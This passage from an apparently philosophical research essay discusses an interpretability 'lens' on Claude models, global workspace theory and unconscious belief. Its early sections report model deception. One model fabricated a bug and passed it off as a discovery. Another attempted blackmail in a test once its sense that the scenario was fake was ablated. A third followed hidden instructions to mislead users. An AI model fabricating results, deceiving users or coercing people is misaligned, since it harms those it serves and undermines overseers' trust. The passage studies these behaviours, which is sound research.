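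The model behaved differently when the opening words committed it to an option it had earlier rejected, for instance in a choice between animal welfare and cheap food. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as an internal objection that the model does not voice. The pattern resembles an avowal gap, but the avowal can hardly count as sincere because the experimenters supplied it, and the conflict concerns a preference rather than a belief. The objection was also in the J-space, which suggests that it was unsaid rather than inaccessible to self-report.

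Other examples involve deception. In one session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception. In a test designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. After the researchers removed a set of such words from its activations, the model said that the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs instead of 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

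In these cases the model, like an ordinary liar, left out something it seemed ready to say. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised deception might bypass the J-space, as line breaks do, so a readout without suspicious words doesn't prove the model is sincere.

### Training the report and changing the behaviour

If a model reasons with the same contents that it is ready to report, then teaching it what to say should change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

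1. They had Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks and stopped each one partway through.
2. At that point they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model 20 ethical principles and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection. They did not train it on how to continue the task.

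In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one, the model was put in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one, and was asked for a progress report. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). In a second test, the model had a hidden instruction to mislead the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

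Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the lens. When the researchers removed 176 vectors for such words, the trained model's score on the bug test rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. On the deception test, removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23. It also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the effect did not depend on the training.

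These results support a link between reporting and reasoning, but they concern ethical principles, and the same link might not hold for judgements of truth. They also suggest how training the cake model to report its truth representation could change its oven code. The training might lead the model to use the content in its reasoning for the first time.

### The comparison with a global workspace

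Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a limited shared space that all of them can read from. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neural version of the theory. In an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they call the discovery a landmark but list several differences between the J-space and the human workspace.

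They objected that the first draft didn't demonstrate "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded by blending the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the blend smoothly. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the activations settled near those for one country or the other.

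Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts were too many, since estimates of human working memory are usually three or four items. The researchers then had the model read lists of unrelated words and found that only about six were present at any one time, and one or two in any single layer. Many of the 25 word vectors therefore seem to represent aspects of the same idea.

The brain also sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers and the model's rereading of its own output may partly make up for this. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self it has is likely to be very different from a person's.

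One test by Gurnee and colleagues bears on self-deception. They gave the model passages that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and told it either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's word vector from the earlier part of the middle band hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. So the model relied on a reportable representation of France to avoid saying "France". Lockie's man similarly has to recognise a threatening memory before he can turn away from it. If a model avoided admitting a belief in this way, the belief would be in its J-space, at least in the earlier layers of the band.

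### How far to trust the lens

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) also includes a commentary by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long. They accept that some of the model's representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a unified stream, because different contents might become available through separate mechanisms. They also point out that the lens picks out vectors that strongly affect later words, which could by itself explain why those vectors influence so much of the model. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they don't know how a content enters the J-space.

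The avowal-gap account doesn't need a unified stream, since it depends only on whether one particular content is available. Butlin and colleagues also draw a more important distinction here, between the J-space and the contents that are really available. The J-space may only approximate those contents, because the lens can name only what a single token expresses. A vocabulary may have a token for "false" but none for "too hot for a sponge cake", so a model could be ready to express that thought without the lens detecting it. The lens also averages over ordinary text, so it might miss contents that the model can put into words only in unusual contexts.

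Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, expects the lens to miss some concepts and flag others that aren't there. He thinks such errors do more harm when researchers use the word vectors to change a model than when they only read from it. He also worried that the vector for "France" might work because it already contains part of "Paris", but he considers this unlikely because Gurnee and colleagues showed that swapping the intermediate concept takes effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer.

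Nanda and two of his students also repeated several experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, perhaps because of the students' set-up or because the model is less capable. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so those tests gave no clear evidence of silent reasoning. The basic method seems to carry over to another model family, but some of the results from Claude may not.

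### Reading and removing a truth representation

To apply the lens to the cake model, the researcher could proceed as follows:

1. She records how high "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" rank in the middle layers when the model has just read the statement about 450°F, and again just before it says "yes". For comparison, she does the same with statements that the model accepts and statements that it openly rejects. She keeps these three words out of the prompt, because merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the J-space.
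2. She makes a steering vector v that points from "true" to "false", and splits it into a J-space component and a remainder: v = v_J + v_R. Since the sums can't subtract words, she would need a separate split for the opposite direction, from "false" to "true".
3. She scales the two parts to the same length and subtracts each in turn from the activations, giving h − βv_J in one run and h − βv_R in another. A random vector of that length serves as a control. In each run she asks whether the statement is true, asks how the model represented it, and has the model write the oven code.
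4. She repeats the run without v_R while holding the J-space contents at their usual values, to rule out an indirect effect through the J-space.

Suppose that "false" ranks high just before the model says "yes", and that removing v_J changes the oven code from 350°F to 450°F. The model would then be using the contrary content and ready to express it, so the content would be merely unsaid.

The result would fit an avowal-gap account better if "false" and similar words never appeared and only removing v_R changed the code, even with the J-space held fixed. Content that the model wasn't ready to say would then be guiding what it does. The researcher would still have to try other questions, because one of them might bring the content into the J-space, as happened with the line count.

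The oven code is a better measure here than the model's answer, because removing v_J could make "false" harder to say, whatever the model takes to be true. The code contains a temperature, so this affects it less. Nanda raises a similar problem with the blackmail test: removing the vectors for words such as "fake" may simply stop a model from saying those words, which would account for some of the change.

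A high rank for "false" would still be ambiguous, because the lens lists words without showing how they fit together. The word might belong to the thought that 450°F is wrong or to the thought that someone might call it wrong. The model could also be ready to mention the first thought without being ready to assert it, like the woman who keeps thinking that she left the gas on.

Even if the word does express the model's verdict on the statement, it makes only a first-order report available, such as "That's false". To say "I represent that statement as false", the model would have to apply the word to its own state. The lens sometimes shows words for mental acts, such as "thinking" and "focused", when a model is holding something in mind, but Gurnee and colleagues say that this is not the norm. They leave open whether a content in the J-space represents another state or is just a more accessible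 representation of the world.

On an avowal-gap account, a first-order report is enough for a belief to count as conscious, but Mellor also requires a second-order belief, the belief that one holds the first. Even if "False" ranked first in every readout, the model's belief might still be unconscious in his sense.
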